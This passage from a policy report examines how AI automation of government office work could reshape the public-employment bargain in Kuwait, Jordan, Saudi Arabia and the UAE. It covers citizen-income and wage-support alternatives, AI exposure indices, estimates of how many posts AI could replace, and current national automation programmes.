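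Golden handshakes would also delay the savings. Saudi Arabia has approved one for government employees, and experts quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Approves ‘Golden Handshake’ Program Inspired by Global Models* expect payouts of 12 to 60 months' salary. If a government pays someone 24 months' salary to leave, it saves nothing on that person for two years. At 60 months, an employee close to retirement might cost less to keep.

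### Turning Kuwait's salaries into a citizen income

Suppose Kuwait went much further and shared out all the money it spends on citizens' government salaries. Paying about 397,000 employees 1,600 dinars a month costs 7.6 billion dinars a year. Arab Times' *Expat boom lifts Kuwait population to 5.31 mln* (2026) counts both foreigners and citizens, and roughly 1.55 million are citizens. The registry and age figures given earlier suggest that about 850,000 of those citizens are aged 20 or over.

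The table also shows the two broader definitions of the wage bill for 2026/27. Both include foreigners' pay, and the one in the last row also includes grants to public bodies, so the government could not redirect all of that money to citizens without taking some of it from someone else.

| Money shared out | Total, dinars a year | Per citizen, dinars a month | Per adult, dinars a month |
|---|---|---|---|
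| Citizens' government salaries | 7.6 billion | 410 | 750 |
| All compensation of employees | 10.1 billion | 540 | 990 |
| Compensation plus grants | 15.8 billion | 850 | 1,550 |

Even on the broadest definition, each adult would get slightly less than the average government salary. If only citizens' salaries are counted, a single clerk's income would fall from 1,600 dinars to 750. The effect on a family depends on how many government salaries it receives and whether children are counted.

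| Household | Government pay now | If each adult gets 750 dinars | If each citizen gets 410 dinars (couple with four children) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple, two government salaries | 3,200 | 1,500 (loses 1,700) | 2,460 (loses 740) |
| Couple, one government salary | 1,600 | 1,500 (loses 100) | 2,460 (gains 860) |
| Couple, no government salary | 0 | 1,500 (gains 1,500) | 2,460 (gains 2,460) |

Couples who both work for the state would lose the most and have the strongest reason to strike, and they know how to organise. Slightly more people would gain than lose, since about 453,000 adults have no government job, but many of them are married to someone who does. The figures leave out what former employees could earn in private jobs, which would reduce their losses.

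This conversion is an upper limit, because it would leave the state no money to pay its Kuwaiti teachers or police. If the state kept half the posts at full pay and shared the rest of the money among adults outside government, each of those adults would get about 490 dinars a month. A clerk who lost a post would then need a private job paying 1,110 dinars a month to keep the same income. Kuwaitis in private firms earn more than that on average, but a clerk who has spent 20 years in a records office may not be able to get such a job.

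Hertog's more modest first stage would pay less now than in 2020. Times Kuwait puts fuel subsidies at 1.77 billion dinars in the 2026/27 budget, close to the amount in the costing, but more Kuwaitis would share it. If children and government employees received the amounts Hertog proposed, other adults would get about 165 dinars a month instead of 213.

Basic Income Today's *New policy paper in Kuwait proposes that a high universal basic income* describes a rival, far more generous plan by Al-Salim, an investment consultant. It would pay every adult citizen about $50,000 a year through existing stipend schemes, with no work required. For 850,000 adults, that would cost about 13 billion dinars a year, half of all government spending in 2026/27, and the state would still have to pay the people who do its work.

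In Jordan, the same conversion would yield very little. Roughly one adult citizen in nine has a public job, which pays about 520 dinars a month on average, so sharing those salaries equally would give each adult citizen about 58 dinars a month.

### Wage support for private jobs

A state can spend less by paying only citizens who take private jobs. In a 2023 essay on the end of the Gulf's old social contract, Hertog proposed new ways of sharing wealth, partly to bring young citizens into private work at acceptable incomes, and used Bahrain as the example. *Redefining the social contract*, a paper by Moujaes, Zaki and colleagues that Hertog wrote with consultants from Strategy&, estimates that Bahrain could save $370 million a year by cutting its public payroll by 10% through attrition and voluntary exits. That would fund about $3,700 a year for each of 100,000 Bahrainis in private firms.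 Bahrainis starting private jobs in 2021 most commonly earned $800 to $925 a month, so the payment would raise their income by about a third.

Their Saudi design gives more to people who earn less. For a monthly private wage w between 4,000 and 10,000 riyals, the supplement would be

0.5 × (10,000 − w)

Someone earning 4,000 riyals would receive another 3,000, and someone earning 6,000 would receive 2,000. Moujaes and colleagues estimate the cost at 57 billion riyals a year for nearly 1.9 million people, or just over a tenth of what the state spends on public salaries. But when a worker gets a raise of 1,000 riyals, the payment falls by 500. A citizen income does not shrink as people earn more, but the state also has to pay it to high earners.

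Wage support would reach many of the outsiders in view three, but not those who cannot find any job. If AI reduces the number of junior office jobs in private firms, more of them will be unable to find work.

### Payments that already exist

Saudi Arabia introduced its Citizen's Account in 2017 to compensate households for higher energy prices. Moujaes and colleagues describe a fictional family that receives 1,400 riyals a month until the father is promoted and the family earns too much to qualify. Limiting the payment by income keeps the cost down, and the programme has lasted through low and high oil prices. But it replaced part of an energy subsidy, and was never large enough, or open to enough people, to replace a government career.

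Kuwait's wage top-ups, called *da'm al-'amala*, come closer to rewriting the bargain as income because they give citizens in private firms a permanent share of the state's money. Moujaes and colleagues credit them with increasing private employment among Kuwaitis. However, the government pays more to people with higher qualifications, whatever their income, and its repeated increases in public salaries have restored part of the pay gap that the top-ups were meant to close. A new payment can therefore last for years alongside the old one, with the state funding both.

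Alaska has the longest record. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create a fund that receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral revenues, and legislators cannot spend the principal. The fund has paid every resident an annual dividend since 1982. *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth* (Kaznacheev, 2026), a sympathetic account published by the Cato Institute, notes that people call the dividend "the third rail of Alaskan politics" because politicians who tamper with it risk their careers.

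Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the dividend in 2016, and since 2018 legislators have decided each year how to divide a withdrawal of about 5% of the fund between the dividend and other spending. The 2025 payment was about $1,000, the lowest in the programme's history after inflation and equal to only about six days of an average Kuwaiti government salary. Alaska shows that a government can pay everyone for more than 40 years, but it doesn't show that people would accept the payment in place of a job.

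Iran tried a payment that was much larger relative to incomes. In December 2010 it raised energy prices sharply and began paying 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, for almost every citizen. Hamid Tabatabai's chapter in *Exporting the Alaska Model* (Widerquist and Howard, 2024) treats the change as a move from price subsidies to a basic income. The money went to heads of household, so many women did not receive their own share directly. Popular resistance to the price rises was limited, but Iran's experience shows that a government can let a payment lose nearly all its value without abolishing it. The amount stayed the same for years while prices rose many times over, and by early 2022 it was worth less than $2 a month at the market exchange rate.

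### Keeping the post and changing the work

Officials in the Gulf more often promise that citizens will keep their jobs and do better work. Al Naqbi (2026) makes this case for Abu Dhabi in *We need AI to make government more human, not less*. The emirate's planned "AI native government" is supposed to free employees for "more complex human tasks" rather than replace them. Staff would supervise AI systems, handle unusual cases and spend more time with people who need help. The UAE is also training officials to use AI.

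Some work of this kind is useful. A clerk with the authority to cancel the mistaken debt notices described under view one would have been worth a salary. Citizens may also want a person to take responsibility when the state refuses them a permit.

It is less clear that there is enough of this work for everyone. In a hypothetical licensing office, 50 clerks each process 20 applications a day. Software then takes over all 1,000 and refers 5% to clerks, who spend an hour on each. If they work 5.5 hours a day, as an official described in Kuwait, the referrals would occupy about nine clerks. To keep all 50 busy, the software would have to refer more than a quarter of the applications.

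The other 41 could inspect building sites or visit elderly people at home, if the state wants more of these services and can train the staff. Some would be good at it, but others took a ministry job because they wanted desk work. If the office instead asks them to approve decisions that are nearly always right, they may stop checking carefully. The job would then have a new title but be as idle as the posts in view two. Better software could also reduce the number of difficult cases.

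Redesigning jobs mainly protects current employees, who keep their salaries. Graduates gain only if the new work requires more staff than the old. The ruler also pays for both the employees and the software, as in view two. If the new work is valuable, though, citizens may regain some of the leverage they would lose under view one, because a strike by the only people authorised to correct the software could stop a service.

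### Would a payment keep people as quiet as a job?

A ruler can give a job to a supporter and deny one to an opponent, whereas a citizen income goes to both. This objection is fairly weak in Kuwait, where the government already employs most working citizens and rarely dismisses them, so it has little of this power to lose. If any citizen might join a revolt, as in Ali and Elbadawi's model, it makes sense to pay everyone. The government could also still punish individuals by revoking their citizenship, since they would presumably lose the payment too. Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019) found in *Refinancing the Rentier State* that Qataris valued benefits open to all above private favours, though a later section considers whether cash wins support.

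The objection is much stronger in Jordan. The monarchy there relies on East Bank families, and an equal payment to all citizens would spread the money far beyond those families and remove a sign of their standing.

Cash also doesn't give people an occupation or the social status of a job. Kuwait's constitution makes work a duty of every citizen, adds that "dignity requires it", and obliges the state to make work available. Freer (2021) points out that the other five Gulf monarchies have similar provisions, so replacing jobs with cash is partly a legal problem. Al-Salim's plan to call the payments salaries looks like an attempt to satisfy the constitution without inventing tasks.

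Hertog replies that a citizen income leaves people free to work, and that $700 a month is too little to live on comfortably without other income. Kaznacheev cites research showing that Alaska's dividend did not reduce overall employment, although part-time work rose slightly. But that dividend is too small to show what people would do with 750 dinars a month. Kuwaiti women, who stand to lose more pay than men by leaving government jobs, would at least have their own money if the state paid each adult separately, which Iran did not do.

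The hardest objection to answer is that citizens may not believe the payments will continue. Freer reports that at a 2021 workshop on Hertog's proposal, Tim Callen of the IMF agreed that cash would distort the economy less than public jobs and said it would be easiest to introduce in Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE. Yet there were few successful examples of a country making the change. An employee who resigns in return for a grant cannot easily get the post back if a later government cuts the grant. Alaska has elected legislators and independent courts, but its constitution did not protect the size of its dividend, and a Gulf ruler faces fewer obstacles to changing a budget.

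The government could reduce this risk by letting current employees keep their posts and offering the new bargain only to people without one. Graduates would then give up only the hope of a secure salary. For a graduate who would otherwise earn nothing, a guaranteed 213 dinars a month is worth about as much on average as a 13% chance of a post paying 1,600. In view three's hypothetical state, that chance could fall to 11% by the fifth year. Even a modest payment could then look better than waiting, provided that graduates trusted it more than Iranians had reason to trust their payments.

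Kuwait has not yet made that offer. *Kuwait forecasts 54.7% rise in fiscal deficit as oil revenues weaken* (Arab News) reports that salaries and subsidies still account for 76% of the 2026/27 budget. *Kuwait allocates 3.9 bln dinars for subsidies in 2026-27 fiscal year* (The Times Kuwait) reports that the government is trying to direct subsidies to eligible people. This is closer to the Saudi approach than to an equal payment for every citizen.

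## How much of the state's office work AI can do, and who does it now

All four views assume that AI can do a large share of the work in government offices. If it can do only a little, rulers have few posts to cut or redesign, and the bargain can continue much as before. Researchers usually study how much AI can do by estimating exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or assist with.

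### Scoring a job task by task

In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, published an index of how exposed each occupation is to generative AI, which produces text, images and code. According to *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), the index starts from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. Its creators scored how far generative AI could automate each task, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI modelling. They then calculated each occupation's average task score, μ, and the standard deviation of its task scores, σ, which measures how much those scores vary.

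Suppose a data entry clerk has five tasks that score 0.75, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.65. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is only 0.03, so AI could do most of every task. A school secretary's five tasks might score 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, for an average of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.28. AI could type the secretary's letters, but a person would still have to look after a sick child.

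The index sorts exposed occupations into four gradients, using the average exposure score of each job's tasks and the spread of those scores. Jobs in Gradient 4, such as data entry clerk, score high on nearly all their tasks. Jobs in Gradient 1 have a lower average and a wide spread. Gmyrek and colleagues treat jobs in the two lower gradients as mostly open to AI assistance and those in the two higher ones as at greater risk of automation. They cite American research that supports using both measures, since it found that demand for workers fell with average exposure and rose with the spread.

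### How an assisted job can still disappear

UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) quotes the index's creators as writing that "few jobs consist of tasks that are fully automatable with current AI technology". This is reassuring for an individual clerk but less so for an office, because an employer can share out the work that remains. If N clerks do the same job, AI takes over a share a of their work, and checking its output takes a share c of their original time, the office needs

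N × (1 − a + c)

clerks. With 100 clerks, 60% of the work automated and 10% of their time spent on checking, it needs 50. AI has not fully automated anyone's job, yet half the posts are unnecessary.

How many posts the state can remove depends on where the clerks work. If the same 100 clerks work in pairs in 50 small towns, each office has enough work for only one, so the state can again remove 50 posts. If they work alone in 100 villages, each clerk has less to do, but the state can't remove any posts without closing offices or moving the work elsewhere.

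Whether AI assists workers or replaces them also depends on how much more work people want done. Economic Research Forum's *The risks of a two-speed AI economy in MENA* points out that in health, education and engineering, AI may raise productivity and increase demand for the service. A private firm that cuts its costs may also find more customers. Demand at a licensing office is more limited, because faster processing does not create many more drivers. The office could use the extra capacity to clear a backlog or answer letters it used to ignore, but after that it would mostly need fewer clerks.

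Employers may reduce the work without dismissing anyone. Gmyrek and colleagues cite American research in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to less exposed ones. The effect was mainly on the number of jobs rather than on pay. These were private employers, but under view three, graduates hoping for government posts would face the same pattern.

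### Clerks, women and the Arab states

Clerical work is the most exposed in nearly every version of these measures. The ILO's *Navigating the digital and artificial intelligence revolution in Arab labour markets* (2025) uses an older method from 2023 that scored tasks against a model about as capable as GPT-4. Even against that model, 24% of clerical tasks were highly exposed and another 58% moderately exposed. In every other broad occupational group, less than 5% of tasks were highly exposed.

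About 17% of jobs worldwide are in the two lower gradients of the newer index and 8% are in the two higher ones, according to Gmyrek and colleagues' study of 135 countries. The highest gradient includes 3.3% of all jobs, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Generative AI and Jobs*. UN News reports that the highest gradient includes 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's, largely because so many clerks are women.

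The ILO's older method puts only 2.2% of jobs in 12 Arab states, or about 1.2 million jobs, at high risk of automation. AI could assist with another 14.6%. The high-risk share is 5.3% for women's jobs and 1.6% for men's. The gap is wider among young people, at 5.9% for women and 1.2% for men.

The regional figures are a poor guide to the risk for citizens in Gulf ministries, because they include the migrants who lay bricks and clean houses. Kuwait's government employs about 16% of the country's workforce. If AI could do a quarter of those government jobs and no others in the country, only 4% of Kuwait's jobs would be at risk. But the share of citizens' jobs at risk would be far higher, because citizens hold most government posts.

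Gmyrek and colleagues' sample includes Jordan and the UAE but no other Gulf monarchy, and their more detailed comparisons leave out the Arab states. In those comparisons, public administration workers were the third most likely to hold automation-prone jobs, behind workers in finance and business services and in transport and communications, after accounting for age, sex and education.

The same job title can also cover different work. Surveys from 46 countries show that people in poorer countries do less analysis and more manual work than people with the same occupation in rich ones. When Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted for this, estimated exposure to AI fell in countries such as Ghana and Sri Lanka and rose in Japan and Singapore. Workers in the most exposed occupations, many of them clerical, used computers less than workers in the next most exposed group and did more physical work, such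 as handling documents. In government, this protection may be temporary. AI cannot do the work of a clerk who spends two hours a day carrying files between floors, but that work disappears once the files are digital.

### Public offices in Egypt, Jordan and Tunisia

*How Exposed Are Workers in MENA to AI?* (AlAzzawi and Hlasny, 2026) provides the closest look at one of the states in this report, Jordan. It matches exposure scores to workers' occupations in national labour surveys from Egypt (2018 and 2023), Jordan (2010 and 2016) and Tunisia (2014, 2022 and 2023). It uses the ILO's 2025 index, an older American index of exposure to AI in general, and a measure of complementarity, θ, which estimates how well a job's conditions suit a person working alongside AI. A job scores high on θ if it involves, for instance, face-to-face communication, responsibility for others or serious consequences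 when something goes wrong.

They then reduced each job's general exposure, E, according to its complementarity:

adjusted exposure = E × [1 − (θ − θ_min)]

where θ_min is the lowest score of any occupation, 0.309. Professionals in Jordan start out slightly more exposed than clerks, at 6.51 against 6.44. But professionals have a θ of 0.613 and clerks only 0.458, so the adjusted figures are about 4.5 for professionals and 5.5 for clerks. The table gives the averages for Jordan in 2016. The columns use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only down a column.

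| Jordan, 2016 | ILO index | General exposure | Complementarity (θ) | Adjusted exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.574 | 6.44 | 0.458 | 5.49 |
| Technicians | 0.397 | 6.25 | 0.562 | 4.68 |
| Professionals | 0.350 | 6.51 | 0.613 | 4.53 |
| Service and sales workers | 0.275 | 5.99 | 0.626 | 4.08 |
| All jobs in education | 0.286 | 6.40 | 0.630 | 4.34 |
| All jobs in health and social work | 0.294 | 6.13 | 0.614 | 4.26 |
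| All jobs in public administration and defence | 0.271 | 5.98 | 0.590 | 4.31 |
| All jobs in Jordan | 0.286 | 6.01 | 0.582 | 4.37 |

Of Jordan, Egypt and Tunisia, Jordan had the workforce most exposed to AI and Tunisia the least. AlAzzawi and Hlasny also sorted jobs by whether they were above or below the median on exposure and on complementarity. Most of Jordan's highly exposed jobs had high complementarity, so AI seemed more likely to assist those workers than replace them. In Egypt, a quarter of all jobs in 2023 had high exposure and low complementarity, the riskiest combination. Tunisia had the smallest share of such jobs in its latest survey, though its apparent improvement since 2014 may be due to a change of survey.

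Public administration, education and health, and commerce each had 40 to 60% of their workers in exposed occupations. But on the ILO index, Jordan's public administration scored slightly below the country's average job, while Egypt's scored well above Egypt's average, at 0.323 against 0.271. Tunisia's was close to average. Jordan's score is probably lower because its public administration includes so many soldiers and police. Its jobs scored about 60 for physical conditions, compared with 51 in Egypt's public administration.

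In AlAzzawi and Hlasny's simple averages, Jordanian women's jobs are more exposed than men's, at 0.322 against 0.280 on the ILO index. One set of their regressions has a negative coefficient for women (−1.49), but it applies only to a baseline group, roughly young, less educated women in unskilled work, who are less likely than men to hold highly exposed jobs. For professional women, a second coefficient (+2.10) more than cancels it. In a simpler version, being a woman makes no statistically significant difference in Jordan after controlling for occupation and sector, so women's higher exposure probably comes from the occupations they work in.

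The Jordanian data end in 2016, before generative AI was in use, but this affects only the mix of occupations, because the exposure scores are recent. Professionals have since become a larger share of the workforce. The averages also include foreign workers, who hardly ever work for the state.

### From office assistants to agents

Most published trials inside civil services tested assistants that help a person write, search and summarise, and are now mainly of historical interest. In late 2024 Britain's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a working day, or the equivalent of some 1,200 posts. But no department could remove those posts, because the saving came a few minutes at a time and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. The Department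 for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial from the same period and found satisfied users but no firm evidence of higher productivity.

An AI agent can carry out a chain of steps on a computer, such as opening an application, checking the address against a register, drafting a reply and filing it, without an employee having to start each step. It can therefore take over a whole process, while an assistant only speeds up parts of it. For this reason, the British trials of assistants provide little evidence about how many posts agents could replace.

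Tests of finished office work are a better guide. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including compliance officers and managers of administrative services. Experienced professionals, who didn't know which work was which, rated the best model's work as good as or better than a human expert's in just under half of cases. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for a newer model. Agents have since become capable of longer and more complicated jobs, so these figures understate what they can do in late 2026.

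GDPval supplied clear instructions and all the necessary files, but a real application may lack a birth certificate or contradict an earlier application, and the agent has to notice. Reliability also matters more in a long process. If a file needs 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes about 82% of files without a mistake (0.99^20). At 99.9% per step, it completes 98%, so a small improvement in accuracy can change how many people an office needs to check the results. Agents can catch some of their own errors, so the real figures could be better.

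### Paper files, separate databases and signatures

Old records are the most obvious obstacle in an Arab ministry. Current models read and write the formal Arabic of official letters well, but handwritten files and poor scans are harder. Written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels, so two different names can look identical, and the same name may have several spellings in Latin letters on passports and foreign documents. An agent could therefore match a land deed to the wrong person, which would be a serious mistake. The problem is temporary, because a ministry has to scan its archive only once and can pass uncertain names to a clerk.

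Unlinked databases are another obstacle, because an AI agent at the housing authority cannot check a record that the civil registry cannot send. Instead, a citizen may have to collect a certificate from one office and take it to a clerk in another. Linking the two databases would let AI do the check, but it would also eliminate most of the work, since neither office would need to issue, stamp or read a certificate. Much of the clerical work that looks hard to automate exists only because databases are not linked.

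The technical work of linking databases is temporary, but officials may not want to link them. A department that controls a register has a reason to keep other departments dependent on it, and its staff have jobs to protect. Privacy rules can also limit data sharing for good reasons.

Kuwait and Jordan have partly removed the need for handwritten signatures. Kuwait passed a law recognising electronic signatures in 2014 and Jordan passed one in 2015, although both exclude certain documents, such as wills. Decisions that the law assigns to an official are harder to automate. If a named official has the legal power to refuse a building permit, an AI agent can prepare the refusal, but the official must still issue it and answer for it on appeal. The government can remove this requirement when it wants to. Even while it remains, it protects few jobs, because one official can sign hundreds of decisions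 that agents have prepared.

Internet access is unlikely to hold governments back. Gmyrek and colleagues found that even in poorer countries, people in automation-prone jobs were mostly already online, while many workers whom AI could have helped were not. Money and skills matter more. On an IMF index of AI preparedness cited by the Economic Research Forum, Saudi Arabia scores 0.58 and Jordan 0.48. The Gulf states can afford to scan archives and hire engineers to connect systems, while Jordan would have to pay for this from a much tighter budget.

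### Who holds the posts

Many people on a government payroll do little office work. Across six countries including Jordan, about half of employed women work in education, health and public administration, according to UN Women's *Women's Employment at Risk in the Arab States*. In Jordan, 53% of employed women and 11% of employed men work in education, health and social work, according to Assaad and Khraise, who count both public and private jobs. Professionals made up 26% of all workers there, and service and sales workers another 26%.

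Teachers and nurses count as exposed because they plan, write reports and keep records. AI can take over some of that work, but hospital wards still need people to turn patients. This fits AlAzzawi and Hlasny's regressions, in which Jordanians in education and health were significantly less likely than comparable workers elsewhere to combine high exposure with low complementarity. Women on Jordan's public payroll may therefore be safer from automation than the general finding about women suggests. Police officers also write reports, but that is not the main purpose of a police force.

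The 2016 scores allow a rough estimate of the share of clerks in Jordan's public administration and defence workforce. The sector averaged 0.271 on the ILO index, and clerks averaged 0.574. If everyone else in the sector had scored as low as craft workers, the least exposed group (0.154), clerks would have made up about 28% of the workforce. If the others had scored the same as unskilled workers (0.236), clerks would have made up about 10%. The true share is probably nearer 10%, because the sector also employs managers and professionals, who score much higher than craft workers.

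### A lower and an upper estimate for Jordan

The survey does not break down Jordan's public employees by occupation, so any estimate of how many posts AI could replace needs several assumptions. The estimate below starts from 1,000 public posts held by Jordanians.

The survey's figures imply that about one in six employed Jordanians is a woman. Combining the shares for women and men then puts about 18% of employed Jordanians in education, health and social work. The lower estimate assumes that 80% of these people work for the state. Since 41% of employed Jordanians have public jobs, those state workers would fill about 350 of the 1,000 posts. The upper estimate assumes 60%, which gives about 260 posts.

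The number of soldiers, police and intelligence officers is a guess. The lower estimate uses 400 posts and the upper uses 250. The remaining posts include drivers, cleaners, engineers and utility workers as well as office staff. The lower estimate assumes that half of these posts are office jobs, and the upper assumes three-quarters. The lower estimate also assumes that AI can do only the 24% of clerical tasks that the ILO rated as highly exposed. The upper adds the 58% rated as moderately exposed, for a total of 82%. Both estimates assume that offices can pool the remaining work, and leave out time spent checking the software.

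| Step | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts held by Jordanians | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Less education, health and social work | 350 | 260 |
| Less soldiers, police and intelligence officers | 400 | 250 |
| Posts left | 250 | 490 |
| Office posts among them | 125 | 368 |
| Share of office work AI can do | 24% | 82% |
| Replaceable posts | 30 | about 300 |

AI could therefore replace between 3% and 30% of Jordan's public posts. The range is wide mainly because of the last two assumptions. The upper figure comes from treating all office staff as clerks, although many are accountants, lawyers or managers whose work is less exposed to AI. The lower figure relies on a 2023 rating that today's agents have clearly surpassed. The number of office workers is probably closer to the lower estimate, given public administration's low score in 2016, but the share of their work that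 AI can do is probably closer to the upper estimate, given AI's progress. If 125 of every 1,000 posts are office posts and AI can do 82% of their work, it could replace about 100 posts in 1,000, or 10%.

Without soldiers and police, the range becomes 5% to 40% of civilian posts. Jordan has 220,000 public employees, apparently all civilians, so its range would be 11,000 to 88,000 posts.

Kuwait publishes even less about what its employees do. If its government jobs were divided among occupations as Jordan's are, AI could replace between 12,000 and 119,000 of the roughly 397,000 that citizens hold. Office staff may well make up a larger share in Kuwait than in Jordan, since Kuwait's government hires most graduates whatever they studied, but only a count by occupation could confirm that.

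Without dismissals, even the posts that AI can replace would take a long time to disappear. Teachers' retirements don't reduce the number of clerks, so attrition can cut these posts only as fast as office staff leave. If 4% of office staff leave each year and the Jordanian government replaces none of them, it would need about seven years to shed the 11,000 posts in the lower estimate and about 42 years to shed the 88,000 in the upper estimate.

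## Whether governments are cutting posts as they automate

The Gulf governments and Jordan have said a lot about automating their offices but very little about how many people will work in them afterwards. Ministries will keep about as many citizens on the payroll if view two is right, and will hire fewer if view one or three is right. Current headcounts cannot show which prediction is right, because most of the programmes are only months old and even a ministry that stopped hiring altogether would lose only about 4% of its staff in a year, at the rate assumed earlier.

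The table covers the position in early December 2026 and includes the Netherlands for comparison. A dash means that comparable figures are missing.

| Country | Plan | In use so far | Change in staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | AI agents to run half of federal services and operations within two years | Automatic work-permit checks; four agents that mostly help staff | — |
| Saudi Arabia | Wider use of AI in public services | Extensive online services | — |
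| Kuwait | AI to modernise government operations | Online services and some automated customs clearance | Kuwaitis in government up 0.5% in the first half of 2026 |
| Jordan | AI to reduce operating costs, 2026–2029 | Online services | — (220,000 employees in November 2026) |
| Netherlands | About 25,000 fewer full-time posts; AI plan due in early 2027 | Nothing yet under the plan | No cuts yet under the plan; up 41% from 2018 to 2025 |

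### The UAE's two-year target

The UAE has the most ambitious plan in the Gulf. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the agents will carry out tasks and make decisions on their own, and ministers' performance assessments will depend on how quickly they adopt them. The government expects lower operating costs and promises to train every federal employee. The announcement sets no target for posts or hiring, and it does not cover the governments of Abu Dhabi, Dubai and the other emirates, which employ their own staff.

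Half of all services could account for very different shares of a ministry's work. Suppose a ministry offers 100 services, the ten busiest receive 80% of applications, and the other 90 split the rest evenly. AI would handle about 89% of applications if the ministry automated those ten and 40 others, but only about 11% if it automated 50 of the less-used ones. A minister could meet the target either way without removing any clerks, because the assessment rewards adoption rather than savings on pay.

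In May the UAE cabinet approved the first phase, which covers services for citizens, residents and businesses as well as general public services. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that the cabinet also launched training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to "new joiners". The mention of new joiners suggests that ministries expect to keep recruiting, but it doesn't show how many people they will hire. Training everyone would be an odd use of money if the government planned to lose a large share of them soon, but it could still hire fewer graduates each year.

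The first four agents followed two days later. One supports procurement teams, one checks data for tax audits, one finds information for staff who answer the public, and one helps technicians fix computer problems. As Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them, most are more like assistants than the independent agents promised in April. Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, seems to be further along. Its chief executive told the same meeting that it had more than 115 agents in areas such as personnel, finance and auditing, and had trained 20,000 employees to build their own. Those figures measure ADNOC's use of AI and don't show whether its payroll grew or shrank.

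The best example of work that AI has already taken over is the checking of work permit documents at the labour ministry. *UAE labour market* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that an AI system now checks passports, contracts and photographs, which has cut the review of each transaction from about ten minutes to less than one. The system has processed more than 11 million transactions automatically. If each one saved nine minutes, the total is 1.65 million hours, or roughly a year's work for 1,000 full-time employees.

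The people who used to do those reviews may have moved to other work, left, or become less busy, and it would be very useful to know which. The ministry also made about 212,000 inspection visits in the first half of 2026, using AI to choose which firms to visit. If it retrained permit clerks as inspectors, that would be an example of the different work described in view four. But a ministry that receives more applications every year may also have used the software to avoid hiring, so that some graduates missed out on posts even though no existing employee lost one.

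On 23 November the UAE government announced Mira, a personal assistant that will renew passports, identity cards and residency permits on a user's behalf. It will reuse personal details so that people don't have to re-enter them (Awienat, 2026, *UAE unveils Mira AI assistant to handle government services*). It will be available only from March 2027 (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). Some of the work it replaces is done outside government. Many people in the UAE pay private typing centres to fill in official forms, and companies employ representatives to deal with permits. Foreigners usually hold these jobs, so Mira could remove many of them without affecting the public-employment bargain.

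Much of the programme is still preparation. In September the government announced agent training for 1,000 citizens from 50 federal bodies (Emarat Al Youm, 2026), and in October it opened a laboratory where ministries can develop services that use agents (Emarat Al Youm, *إطلاق مختبر تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد في الخدمات الحكومية*, 2026). In late November it enlisted nine technology companies to help train the 80,000 employees (Ata, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, 2026). *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) still describes the 50% target as two years away, as officials did in April. Taken literally, that moves the deadline from April to November 2028, although it may just be loose wording.

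Officials' statements about staff have been reassuring but vague. Sheikh Mohammed said in April that the government was proud of all its employees. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the project, told a workshop of 600 employees in June that the aim was better efficiency, productivity and services, Emarat Al Youm reported. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quotes another official, Huda Al Hashimi, as saying "Human leads, AI enables". Abu Dhabi's promise to free employees for more complex tasks, mentioned under view four, goes a little further. A ministry could keep all these promises to its current staff and still leave posts empty when people retire. The promises are therefore evidence against the dismissals that view one would allow, but not against view three.

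### Saudi Arabia and Kuwait

Arab News' *How AI could reshape Saudi public services* (2026) describes a possible next phase in which AI would help the government organise services around events in citizens' lives, rather than improve them one at a time. Saudi Arabia ranked sixth in the United Nations' 2024 index of digital government, but the index measures online services, telecommunications and education, so a government can rise in it without cutting clerical jobs.

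The Saudi programme most likely to reduce posts is the golden handshake described under view four, which pays government employees to leave. A ministry with spare capacity could use it to shrink its staff without dismissing anyone. Its effect will depend on how many people accept and whether ministries refill the posts they leave.

Arab Times' *Kuwait aims to modernize govt operations through AI* (2026) reports an official description of AI as a necessity rather than a "technological luxury". The stated aims are better services and more accurate decisions. The article came out on 21 October, between two batches of nominations that put forward more than 6,000 citizens for government posts in less than four weeks.

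Kuwait also has the most useful recent headcount. The civil registry recorded about 2,000 more Kuwaitis in government in mid-2026 than at the end of 2025, although the statistical bureau's count of working Kuwaitis fell. The registry figures and the nominations fit view two only loosely, because some of the new employees may be teachers or nurses, and the government has barely begun to use AI agents, so it has not yet had to decide whether to keep clerks whose work software could do.

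### Jordan counts its employees

The Government of Jordan's *Public Sector Reform Road map* for 2026 to 2029 gives lower operating costs as one reason to use AI. During the previous programme, which ended in 2025, officials prepared workload studies to find out how many employees government bodies needed and whom they could move elsewhere. The stated purpose was redeployment, though a government planning cuts would need the same studies.

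By the government's own account, redeployment will be difficult. It has no integrated digital system for managing staff and no medium- or long-term workforce plan, and it has done little to retrain people or move them to other posts. Its training institute trains about 24,000 employees a year, so training all 220,000 once would take about nine years.

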